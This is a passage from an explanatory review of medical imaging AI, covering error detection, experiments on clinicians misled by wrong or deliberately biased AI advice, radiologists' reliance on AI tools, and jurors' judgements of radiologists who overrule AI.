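The networks were research models, and at each site roughly half or more of their flags were false. Results might differ for a commercial product with fewer false flags, or for networks designed to be interpretable, such as *MedicalPatchNet*, a recent model for chest X-rays. Its developers used the data of Saporta and colleagues to compare how well its maps and Grad-CAM's locate findings. That comparison did not test whether the maps reveal errors.

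### Referring uncertain cases to a doctor

The margin did better than the heatmaps but is a weak detector of false flags. Its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.69, except for the 121-layer network at Stanford, where it was 0.61. In Hanoi, 504 of that network's 1,160 flags were correct, and discarding the less confident half of the flags would lose 168 of these, a third. The most a hospital can safely do with that half is therefore to have a doctor check it with particular care.

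For missed findings, the margin's AUROC was above 0.8 at the NIH and in Hanoi. At Stanford, it was only 0.70 for the 121-layer network and 0.59 for the transformer, probably partly because the margin measures distance from the threshold. If a hospital's X-rays lower all the scores for edema, a patient with edema can score far below the threshold and count as a confident negative. Confidence is then least reliable where the threshold has failed, which is where a hospital most needs a warning.

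Bernhardt and colleagues found that no elaborate measure consistently beat the plain score. Methods that are better at recognising unfamiliar images, or that make scores match actual probabilities more closely, were not necessarily better at detecting errors on familiar images. In 2026, Steinmetz and colleagues tested measures of uncertainty on medical images taken under changed conditions, and released their software as *FailCatcher*. Chapagai and colleagues report that no measure consistently beat the simple baselines in that benchmark either.

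A better detector would probably need information the score leaves out. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, examine the part of a network's internal numbers that hardly affects its confidence, and check whether it is typical of the class the network chose. Their method matched or improved on the plain score in 382 of 385 tests on images that differed from the training data, with larger gains where the plain score was worse. The test sets they name contain everyday photographs and similar pictures, so it is unclear whether the method would work on X-rays, where the difference between a sick and a healthy patient can be a faint shadow.

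In selective classification, the software accepts only outputs whose confidence, however it is measured, is above a cut-off, and refers the rest to a person. *ShiftGuard* (2026) sets the cut-off with a statistical guarantee on the error rate among accepted outputs. For example, suppose a hospital checks 59 accepted outputs and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 5%, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. If it tries ten cut-offs, there is a greater chance that one will pass by luck, so each needs 104 correct outputs in a row to keep the same overall confidence.

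Such a guarantee holds only for images like those used in the check. *ShiftGuard* reports experiments only on images of the same kind as the training data, and cautions against reading its name as a claim that the method detects changed conditions. A cut-off that a vendor has certified at one hospital could fail at the next, as the edema threshold did. The new hospital would have to repeat the check on its own X-rays, and with networks like these it might find no useful cut-off for flags. In Hanoi, even among the more confident half of the 121-layer network's flags, 42% were wrong.

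## Experiments in which clinicians received wrong AI advice

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether clinicians reject a model's advice when its heatmap is obviously misplaced. Their randomised experiment, with 457 hospital clinicians, appeared in *JAMA* in December 2023. For some patients the heatmap highlighted bones instead of lungs, and the clinicians did almost as badly when they saw the heatmap as when they didn't.

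### A pneumonia score that measured age

The participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat inpatients. Each worked through nine vignettes (short written cases) of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly fail to exchange enough oxygen and carbon dioxide. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, physical examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinician then judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways), or any combination of them.

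According to The Hospitalist, the first two vignettes had no AI input and set a baseline, six included a model's predictions, and one included advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased (AHRQ PSNet, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, 2024). The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps alongside the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

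The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models. The researchers trained a network to predict a patient's age from the X-ray and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia, so patients aged 80 or over scored high whether or not they had the disease. The researchers had built this shortcut themselves, so they knew its cause. The heatmaps highlighted the collar bones, chest bones and spine, where low bone density is a sign of old age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered such heatmaps obvious and expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly.

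On their own, the clinicians made 73% of their judgements correctly. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the results with AI (changes from the baseline, in percentage points, are in brackets):

| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% (+2.9) | 77.4% (+4.4) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3) | 63.9% (−9.1) |

In 100 judgements, a clinician would make 27 errors alone and about 38 with the biased AI predictions. Heatmaps prevented only about two of the 11 extra errors, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without heatmaps, most of the extra errors were diagnoses of diseases the patients did not have.

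Jabbour argues that a clinician has to understand both what a heatmap communicates and the explanation itself. A doctor may see the bright patch over the spine and not realise that the prediction isn't based on the lungs. Of the participants, 66.7% did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. They also treated respiratory failure and were not specialists in reading X-rays. The Hospitalist lists this among the study's limits, because other clinicians might understand the heatmaps better.

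The University of Michigan overstates the result when it says that clinicians "aren't able to catch" bad advice. More than 60% of their judgements were still correct with the biased model, and an average does not show how many clinicians recognised the bad advice. But Jabbour's experiment is good evidence against relying on heatmaps as a safeguard. Chapagai and colleagues found that heatmaps seldom look wrong when a flag is wrong, and even though the heatmaps in Jabbour's experiment did look wrong, this hardly helped the clinicians.

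### Wrong advice for radiologists

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether wrong AI advice would mislead radiologists. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but which the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

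*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning (Sánchez, 2026), reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

These gaps of 37 to 60 points are not directly comparable with Jabbour's 11. Dratsch's figures are differences between wrong and right advice, whereas Jabbour compared clinicians who had wrong advice with clinicians who had none. Suppose a radiologist would rate 60% of mammograms correctly alone, 80% with right advice and 20% with wrong advice. The gap between right and wrong advice is 60 points, but wrong advice lowers the radiologist's unaided accuracy by only 40.

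A smaller British experiment measured the harm directly. Ten breast-screening readers in the National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader detected 71% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked at these cancers less often and for a shorter time when using the AI. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and the researchers deliberately filled the test set with AI errors. The direction still matters because doctors who read every image are supposed to catch what the software misses, and here the software made them less likely to do so.

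### A box around the wrong place

Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of explanation other than heatmaps in an experiment with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician read eight chest X-rays, first alone and then with a diagnosis from a simulated AI assistant. A "local" explanation drew a box around the suspicious area, while a "global" explanation showed similar X-rays from earlier patients. The assistant also stated its confidence, and a quarter of its advice was wrong. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which published the study, summarises it in *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024).

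With right advice, physicians diagnosed 92.8% of cases correctly if they saw a box and 85.3% if they saw similar cases. With wrong advice, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over all the advice, with a quarter of it wrong, accuracy averages 75.5% with the box and 70.5% with similar cases. The average alone doesn't show that the box's advantage comes entirely from cases where the advice was right.

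The box also led physicians to agree or disagree with the advice faster than similar cases did, even when the advice was wrong. The study found no sign that they spent longer on wrong advice than on right advice. Every physician saw one of the two explanations, so the study did not compare either with a diagnosis given without an explanation.

Some of this deference may have little to do with AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. If this result is typical, reminding doctors that a suggestion comes from a computer won't stop them from deferring to it.

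### Whether experience or training protects

Experience helped in the mammography experiment, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases in which the AI's advice was wrong. Other evidence is less clear. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study, compared radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, with students. The radiographers were more accurate whether the AI was right or wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study grouped newly qualified radiographers with those who had long careers, which may have hidden an effect of experience. Participants also worked on their own devices, where fine detail is harder to see than on hospital monitors.

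In Prinster's experiment, experts rated wrong advice as much less useful than correct advice, while non-experts saw a smaller difference. But both radiologists and other physicians tended to trust the AI's diagnosis more quickly when it came with a box, whether or not the diagnosis was correct.

There is little evidence on whether teaching doctors about AI protects them from its errors. Sánchez reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Half could consult a language model whose advice contained serious planted errors in three of six vignettes, and they reasoned less accurately than the half whose model had no planted errors. The course therefore did not fully protect them. It may have reduced the harm, but the trial could not measure this because it included no untrained physicians.

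### Hiding the wrong predictions

Selective classification, in which software withholds its prediction in doubtful cases and leaves them to a doctor, could limit the harm from wrong predictions. Developers usually estimate the benefit by assuming that doctors who receive no prediction decide as they would without the software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The patients again had respiratory failure, and the main results concern treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that drain excess fluid) for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

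Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The software showed 125 clinicians all its predictions. For the other 134, it replaced the wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you". The researchers used the known diagnoses to identify every wrong prediction. They also hid some correct predictions, about 11% of all those hidden, to imitate an imperfect detector. This simulated detector was still far better at identifying wrong predictions than any confidence measure in the previous section.

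On the predictions that the software would hide, the results were:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions removed nearly all the extra unneeded treatments but did not reduce the extra missed treatments. Overall accuracy remained seven percentage points lower than without AI. That difference was not statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was significant. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in respiratory failure, so such a system could improve a hospital's accuracy and still leave some patients worse off.

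The clinicians may have taken a hidden prediction as a "no", even though they had ticked a box to confirm that it did not indicate whether the patient had the disease. Another possible reason is that the diseases still on display came to mind more easily than the hidden one. Something similar may have happened to the British mammography readers, who looked less at cancers that the software had not marked.

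Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software in practice, and by only two among those who had. People who have used such software may have learned what a missing prediction means. But the experienced users were also older, more often men and more often physicians. The researchers did not test the difference for significance because the groups were too small.

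### Step-by-step explanations from GPT-4

A language model, unlike a heatmap, can write out its reasoning, and a doctor can compare each step with the scan. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* that such step-by-step explanations raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 points over working without AI. This is the most favourable recent result for explanations.

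Researchers recruited 101 US radiologists and gave each the same 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* picture quiz, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Every case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. A control group of 24 had no AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation (24 radiologists), a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each (30), or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis (23). The researchers did not remove GPT-4's mistakes from the output.

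| Format | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first answer) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

(The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation that came with the wrong diagnosis was itself correct.)

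Spitzer and colleagues conclude that written reasoning helps physicians recognise when the model is wrong. The results support this to some extent, because radiologists followed the wrong first answer in a list of five diagnoses far more often than a wrong diagnosis with reasoning. The researchers suggest that five named options create an illusion of completeness. But only the comparison with a single diagnosis isolates the effect of reasoning, and radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often with and without the reasoning.

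Most of the benefit of the step-by-step advice came from cases in which GPT-4 was right. A radiologist can reach the right diagnosis by accepting correct advice or by overriding wrong advice and finding the answer. The step-by-step advice was correct in 80% of cases, and radiologists accepted it in at least 90.8% of those, which gives a correct diagnosis in at least 72.6% of all cases. The single diagnosis was correct in 75% of cases, and radiologists accepted it in at most 90.1% of those, which gives at most 67.6%. The step-by-step group was 7.2 percentage points more accurate overall, so at least five of those points came from cases in which GPT-4 was right and at most about two from cases in which it was wrong.

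With the step-by-step format, radiologists accepted 90.8% of correct diagnoses that came with correct reasoning and 94.0% of those that came with incorrect reasoning. The cases differed, so the small difference means little, but there is no sign that errors in the reasoning made radiologists more sceptical, as would be expected if they had been checking it closely. According to the paper, the correctness of the explanation had limited influence on whether radiologists followed the advice.

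Spitzer and colleagues also analyzed only the cases in which the AI's advice was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Radiologists diagnosed 94.0% of these correctly with the step-by-step format, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the single diagnosis and 77.6% without AI. The researchers report no significant effect of the step-by-step format in this comparison, but they reasonably object that it leaves out the cases in which the AI made the most difference. The test is also weak because, judging by the percentages and group sizes, it included only eight of the 20 cases.

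However, in a statistical model of all the cases that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists' odds of answering correctly were still about 1.7 times as high with the step-by-step format as with a single diagnosis. The format may well make radiologists more willing to accept good advice. Each of these groups had only 23 or 24 radiologists, so some of the difference could also be due to who happened to be in them.

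GPT-4 alone still did better than every group of radiologists, so the radiologists also lost accuracy by rejecting correct advice. Sánchez describes a more extreme example from general medicine. Fifty physicians scored a median of 76% on difficult written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. If an explanation made doctors more suspicious of all advice, they would catch more errors but also reject more correct advice.

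### What other studies of explanations measured

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies, published up to November 2025, in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. Explanations reportedly improved clinicians' understanding in 25 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, trust in 24 of 33, and diagnosis or other decisions in 23 of 34.

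Greater trust is an advantage only if the software is reliable. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong output. Two found an improvement, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the two studies that found harm, researchers chose cases that the AI had misclassified, and clinicians went along with the AI in 86% of them. Both studies that found an improvement designed their explanations to prevent over-reliance, for instance by presenting contrasting explanations instead of supporting a single answer.

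The evidence is also limited. The median study had ten clinicians, and the largest had 118 participants, who were not experts. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias, and they automatically gave this rating to any study with fewer than ten clinicians. The review cannot include the experiments of Jabbour (457 clinicians) and Prinster (220), because both are larger than its largest study. Their results on wrong advice are less encouraging.

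One of the better studies measured the effects of AI predictions and explanations separately. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans under three conditions in sequence. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when a heatmap accompanied the predictions. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. Comparing only the first and last conditions would have shown a six-point gain for "explainable AI", although nearly all of it came from the predictions. Such comparisons may account for some of the positive results in the review by Ud Din and colleagues, because it accepts either no AI or AI without explanations as the baseline for diagnostic accuracy.

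By contrast, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reported that explanations helped radiologists who were looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays from Stanford. A doctor can confirm a lesion by looking at the place a heatmap marks, which is much easier than working out whether a patient's breathlessness comes from the heart or the lungs. Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helps most when a doctor can easily check its output. But only seven of the 50 X-rays in the lesion experiment showed a lesion, so any result on missed lesions is based on very few images. And in Prinster's experiment, physicians could check the area inside the box just as easily, yet most of them still got the diagnosis wrong when the advice was wrong.

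### What a vignette leaves out

These experiments use artificial error rates because researchers need many errors to measure how clinicians respond to them. Half of the AI predictions in Jabbour's first study came from biased models, and 30% of Dratsch's later suggestions were wrong. A hospital would need to know the overall effect at its own error rate. In Jabbour's study, predictions with heatmaps raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 points when the model was unbiased and lowered it by 9.1 points when it was biased. These effects would cancel out if about a third of cases had biased predictions. If only 5% did, clinicians would still be 3.7 points more accurate on average than without AI, although the patients in that 5% would be worse off.

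This calculation assumes that people respond to rare errors as they do to common ones, which may not be true. Dratsch needed only ten correct suggestions to establish trust in a fictitious product, and doctors may be even less watchful with a real one that has been right for months. The experiments could therefore exaggerate how often wrong advice does harm while underestimating the harm when it occurs.

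A mistake in a vignette also has no consequences. For the 2025 study, Jabbour and colleagues told participants that the nine cases would take about 20 minutes and paid them with a $50 gift card. Clinicians with a real patient might think harder, and they might ask a colleague or order another test, which a survey doesn't allow. But they might also have less time. According to AuntMinnie, an editorial published with the *JAMA* study warned that time pressure was likely to compound errors from automation bias.

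The review by Ud Din and colleagues includes one real-time trial, and its result differed from those of the vignette studies. In the trial, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps while treating patients. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses, so the AI neither helped nor misled them.

An experiment that lasts 20 minutes also cannot show what people learn over months. A hospital doctor may learn which AI flags to distrust after seeing enough cases where the supposed pneumonia did not respond to antibiotics. She may also lose practice at working without AI. Sánchez reports that specialists at four Polish endoscopy centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. The study only compared two three-month periods, so changes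 in the patients or the season could also explain the fall.

Trials in routine care show the overall effect on patients much better than vignettes do. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more frequent with AI (1.55 compared with 1.76 per 1,000), so the software's misses and the readers' deference to it did not outweigh the benefit. These totals don't show how the radiologists behaved when the software missed a cancer.

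## Three hospital departments deciding whether to use results they could not explain

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied radiologists in three departments of a large US teaching hospital, which they call Urbanside. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours watching the radiologists make more than 1,000 diagnoses, and they held 33 interviews. Each department had its own AI tool, and none of the tools explained its results. The chest radiologists regularly changed their diagnoses after seeing the AI's output, while the breast and children's radiologists rarely did.

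### The tools at Urbanside

All three tools used neural networks and had done well in published tests. In every department, radiologists made their own judgement before looking at the AI's result.

| | Chest | Breast | Children's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find lung nodules that may be cancer | Find breast cancer | Estimate the maturity of a child's bones |
| Images | CT scans in thin slices, often with earlier scans | Mammograms, earlier images, sometimes ultrasound | One X-ray of the hand |
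| AI output | A circle around each suspected nodule | A star, triangle or plus sign on each suspected cancer | An age in years and months, and "normal" or "abnormal" |
| Usual response to a contradiction | Examine the area, often change the diagnosis | Glance at the area and dismiss the mark | Look at the X-ray again and keep the original answer |

In each department, the AI and the radiologist disagreed in most of the cases observed. For lungs and breasts, this usually meant the tool had marked additional areas. The bone-age tool's result roughly matched the radiologist's in only about a third of cases, even though published studies had found over 95% agreement on whether a child's bone age was normal. Both figures can be true because two different bone ages can fall within the normal range.

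### What radiologists did when the AI contradicted them

On a chest CT, a nodule is a small white spot among hundreds of normal ones, many of them blood vessels. Radiologists tell them apart by scrolling through the neighbouring slices, because a vessel continues from slice to slice while a nodule ends abruptly. They could check any spot the AI had circled in the same way, and they also adjusted the contrast and looked at older scans. Lebovitz and colleagues call such checks "AI interrogation practices". One radiologist checked three unexpected circles, accepted two and rejected the other. Another rejected two circles after recognising the ends of bones, which can look like nodules. When a technical fault made the AI results unavailable, a third radiologist messaged and then phoned the technician, put the case aside, and only reluctantly wrote her report without them.

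The breast radiologists each read images from over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a case. They usually dismissed the AI's marks after a quick look, often because earlier images showed that the marked scar or calcium deposit had not changed. One complained that the tool had marked some deposits but not others that looked the same to her. They also disregarded missing marks, and would go ahead with a biopsy of a worrying area even if the tool had not marked it. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back about an unmarked area, and a colleague then judged it benign. Following the AI's result might have spared the patient the extra visit, but nobody could be sure that the result was right without long-term follow-up.

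In the children's department, radiologists compared hand X-rays with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age. The tool gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months, which were too precise to check against the textbook. One radiologist estimated a boy's bone age at eight to nine years, while the tool put it close to ten. She checked the X-ray against the textbook again, found nothing new and kept her answer. Her colleagues wondered whether the tool gave more weight to the wrist than they did. A saliency map might have given them a clue. One was available for the underlying algorithm, but Urbanside had not installed it.

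### Why the chest department used the results

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three things influence a radiologist's decision: whether the tool reduces her uncertainty, how much time she has, and how many other ways she has to examine the case. Lack of time clearly discouraged the breast radiologists. The chest radiologists were also busy, and checking the circles slowed them down, but they accepted this because they believed the tool found nodules they would miss.

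A more convincing explanation for the difference is that a second look at the image answered the chest radiologists' main question more often. They found it harder to spot nodules than to assess them, and a circle showed them where to look. The breast radiologists struggled more to decide whether an abnormality they had already seen was malignant, and a star on the image did not help with that. The ability to check the image doesn't fully explain the difference, since the breast radiologists had earlier images and could zoom in.

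The chest radiologists learned which normal structures their tool tended to circle and checked each circle against the scan, though they did not find out how the tool worked. An unexplained result can therefore be useful if a doctor can verify it herself. Checking the circles doesn't help when both she and the software miss a nodule, because the nodule isn't circled.

The three departments differed in so many ways that the study can't show which difference mattered most. It also didn't measure whether the chest radiologists' revised diagnoses were more accurate. Radiologists in the other two departments mostly ignored the AI results, so their patients received much the same diagnoses as they would have without AI. Lebovitz and colleagues describe this use of AI as close to automation, which would be fair only if the radiologists had accepted the results without thinking.

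Mammography software has also changed since 2019. In the Swedish screening trial described in the previous section, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, and only those scoring 10 went to two radiologists. Conti, Capetti and colleagues, in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, add that the readers first looked at each examination without the AI's marks, then with them. Because the score determined whether a second radiologist read the examination, it could affect a patient's care even if the radiologist ignored every mark.

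### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude, here the belief that a tool's results are good, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is what a doctor does with those results, which researchers can measure by comparing her diagnosis before and after she sees them. Reliance is appropriate if she follows the AI when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Judging this requires knowing the correct diagnosis.

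Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree 100 times about whether a finding is present, so that one of them is right each time. In this invented example, she has come to trust the tool more by her sixth month with it:

| | First month | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, she follows it | 20 | 30 |
| AI right, she rejects it | 20 | 10 |
| AI wrong, she follows it | 10 | 30 |
| AI wrong, she rejects it | 50 | 30 |
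| Her final diagnosis is correct | 70 | 60 |
| Her trust on a scale from 1 to 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 |

She now follows the AI 60 times instead of 30, and her diagnoses are worse. A survey that measured only trust would show an improvement. But if the AI had been right in 80 of the 100 disagreements, the same change would have raised her correct diagnoses from about 57 to 70. So whether radiologists should rely more on a tool depends on who is usually right when they disagree with it.

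The answer varies widely. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, the AI was right in 55% of its disagreements with consultants and 67% of those with junior residents. Most of these disagreements were over images that did show cancer, which would be very unusual in ordinary screening, so the percentages may not apply there. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tells of the opposite experience with patients who have osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones brittle. When at least five radiologists contradicted the AI, they were right in 76 of 86 cases. (Counting only cases in which most of the radiologists agreed with one another favours the radiologists.)

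Hospitals could measure reliance on AI without asking staff. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes how to track how often each reader agrees with the AI from one session to the next. An increase could mean that the reader has learned when the tool is right or has stopped checking its output. In the example above, agreement rises while accuracy falls, so a hospital would also need the correct diagnoses for at least a sample of cases.

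### False alarms and loss of interest

Surveys are less direct than observation, but they cover newer tools and more workplaces. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely for a national US network and had access to an FDA-cleared tool that marks suspected bleeding on head CTs. About half (51%) said they trusted the tool's output when it agreed with their own interpretation, and only two said they trusted it when it disagreed.

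Trust of this kind can reassure a radiologist but does little to correct her, because the tool can correct a diagnosis only by contradicting it. The answers don't prove that the radiologists ignored correct flags, since someone who distrusts a flag may still look again and change her mind, as the chest radiologists at Urbanside did. Self-reports may also miss habits that people don't notice. Only four of the 65 said they looked less carefully at a scan after a negative AI result, but eye tracking showed that the British mammography readers in the previous section looked less at cancers the software had missed.

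The radiologists complained mainly about false alarms. Only 18.5% found them infrequent enough to be acceptable. About a third said that the extra time spent on them outweighed the tool's benefits, as did more than half of the brain imaging specialists. Only 11% thought the tool made them faster, and 29% would recommend keeping it. Participation was voluntary, so annoyed users may have been more likely to answer. Even so, many false alarms are to be expected because bleeding is rare on the scans such a network reads.

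In an earlier British audit, *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (2024), a tool for detecting brain bleeds raised 69 false alarms and missed 16 bleeds. About 42% of its flags were false, going by the published rates. The auditing radiologist attributed most of the false alarms to patient movement, tumours or calcium deposits, but found no reason for five. The attributed causes are only plausible guesses based on what was visible in the scan, but they can still help radiologists learn to recognise such look-alikes and reject the flags quickly.

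*Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* reports interviews with staff at several stages of a system's introduction, which suggest how frequent mistakes affect use over time. During the rollout, a trainee described the system's output as "just a splatter approach". After the rollout, some staff used it as a checklist for complicated images, but a consultant was still annoyed that it had circled faeces in the bowel. Staff gradually stopped treating the system as an active aid and consulted it if they felt like it. An absurd false alarm is easy to reject and does the patient little harm, but it may make doctors less willing to look at the next mark, which could be correct.

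Other false alarms are harder to reject. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, which covers chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service, one radiologist said the AI flagged the roots of the lungs in young patients. The radiologist would have called these X-rays normal without the AI, but now asked a colleague to look at them too, which took up the colleague's time. Another radiologist accepted the false alarms as a consequence of the tool's sensitivity. Staff also worried about missed disease, and one had found several cancers that the software had not detected.

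Clinicians in an emergency department were much happier with a tool that detects fractures. *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* reports that they found it easy to use and appeared to rely heavily on its accuracy. But results took eight minutes on average, which may have discouraged some clinicians from waiting. The share of patients staff had to phone after their visit did not change. The survey had only 56 respondents, but this is another case in which clinicians' satisfaction is little evidence of whether patients benefited.

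In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, several radiologists described a routine like the chest department's. They said that they read the X-ray, form a preliminary diagnosis, consult the AI and then return to the X-ray to examine any difference. Nobody observed whether they do this on a busy day. In *Human-AI Interaction With AI-Assisted Tumor Overlays in Pediatric Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, radiologists who double-checked an AI's suggestions on children's scans took longer to read them.

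Departments sometimes abandon a tool for reasons unrelated to its errors. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* followed eight English radiotherapy departments, six of which used software to outline organs that radiation should spare. Several had to replace a product because its manufacturer left the market, and one used three different tools in three consecutive years. Only two departments reported auditing their use of AI. Staff who have learned where one tool tends to err have to learn this again for the next, and without an audit they may take a long time to notice its weaknesses.

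Testing a tool on local patients could shorten this process and give radiologists a relevant basis for confidence. In the 2025 study *Radiologists' Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening*, radiologists' confidence in AI was highest, at 9.3 out of 10, if it had been tested on local data.

### How jurors judge a radiologist who overrules the AI

Fear of lawsuits also affects how radiologists treat a result they can't explain. Of the radiologists surveyed by Del Gaizo and colleagues, 32% felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI. An experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, suggests that they have reason to. The researchers asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits against a radiologist, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. Brown University's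 *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

| What the jurors read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist missed the bleed; no mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed it too | About 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found it, and the radiologist did not | Nearly 75% |

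Jurors judged the radiologist much more harshly when the AI disagreed with her, but only slightly more leniently when it agreed. Bernstein thinks people tend to imagine AI is infallible and become more sympathetic to the radiologist when they learn it isn't. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors who learned the AI's error rate also judged her less harshly when the AI had found the abnormality.

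For a radiologist who has rejected a flag, the relevant error rate is the share of flags that are false, which was 84% in the first section's example. A radiologist who rejects a flag from such a tool will usually be right, but juries see the cases in which she was wrong and a patient was harmed. They don't see the hundreds of false flags she correctly rejected. Brady describes hindsight bias more generally, and quotes a radiologist's warning that jurors find it hard to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out to them.

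Whether a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result also affects the verdict. In the same team's follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. When she had read the scan only once, with the AI's result in front of her, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when she had read it first without the AI and then again with it. Her mistake and the patient's brain damage were the same in both versions.

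Reading everything twice takes longer, as Bernstein acknowledged in an interview with AJMC (2026). It is also unclear whether doing so would help a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too. These participants judged short written cases, whereas a real jury would hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence.

Patients may put similar pressure on doctors. In the 2025 experiment *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, people disapproved of radiologists who found less than the AI and recommended less testing, but on average did not disapprove of those who found more. Like the juror results, this gives radiologists a reason to order another test whenever the AI flags something, even if they think the flag is false. A negative AI result doesn't have the opposite effect, and the breast radiologist, for example, would not cancel a biopsy because of one.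 A hospital could therefore do more unnecessary tests even if its AI missed findings as often as it raised false alarms.

### Who answers for an error nobody can explain

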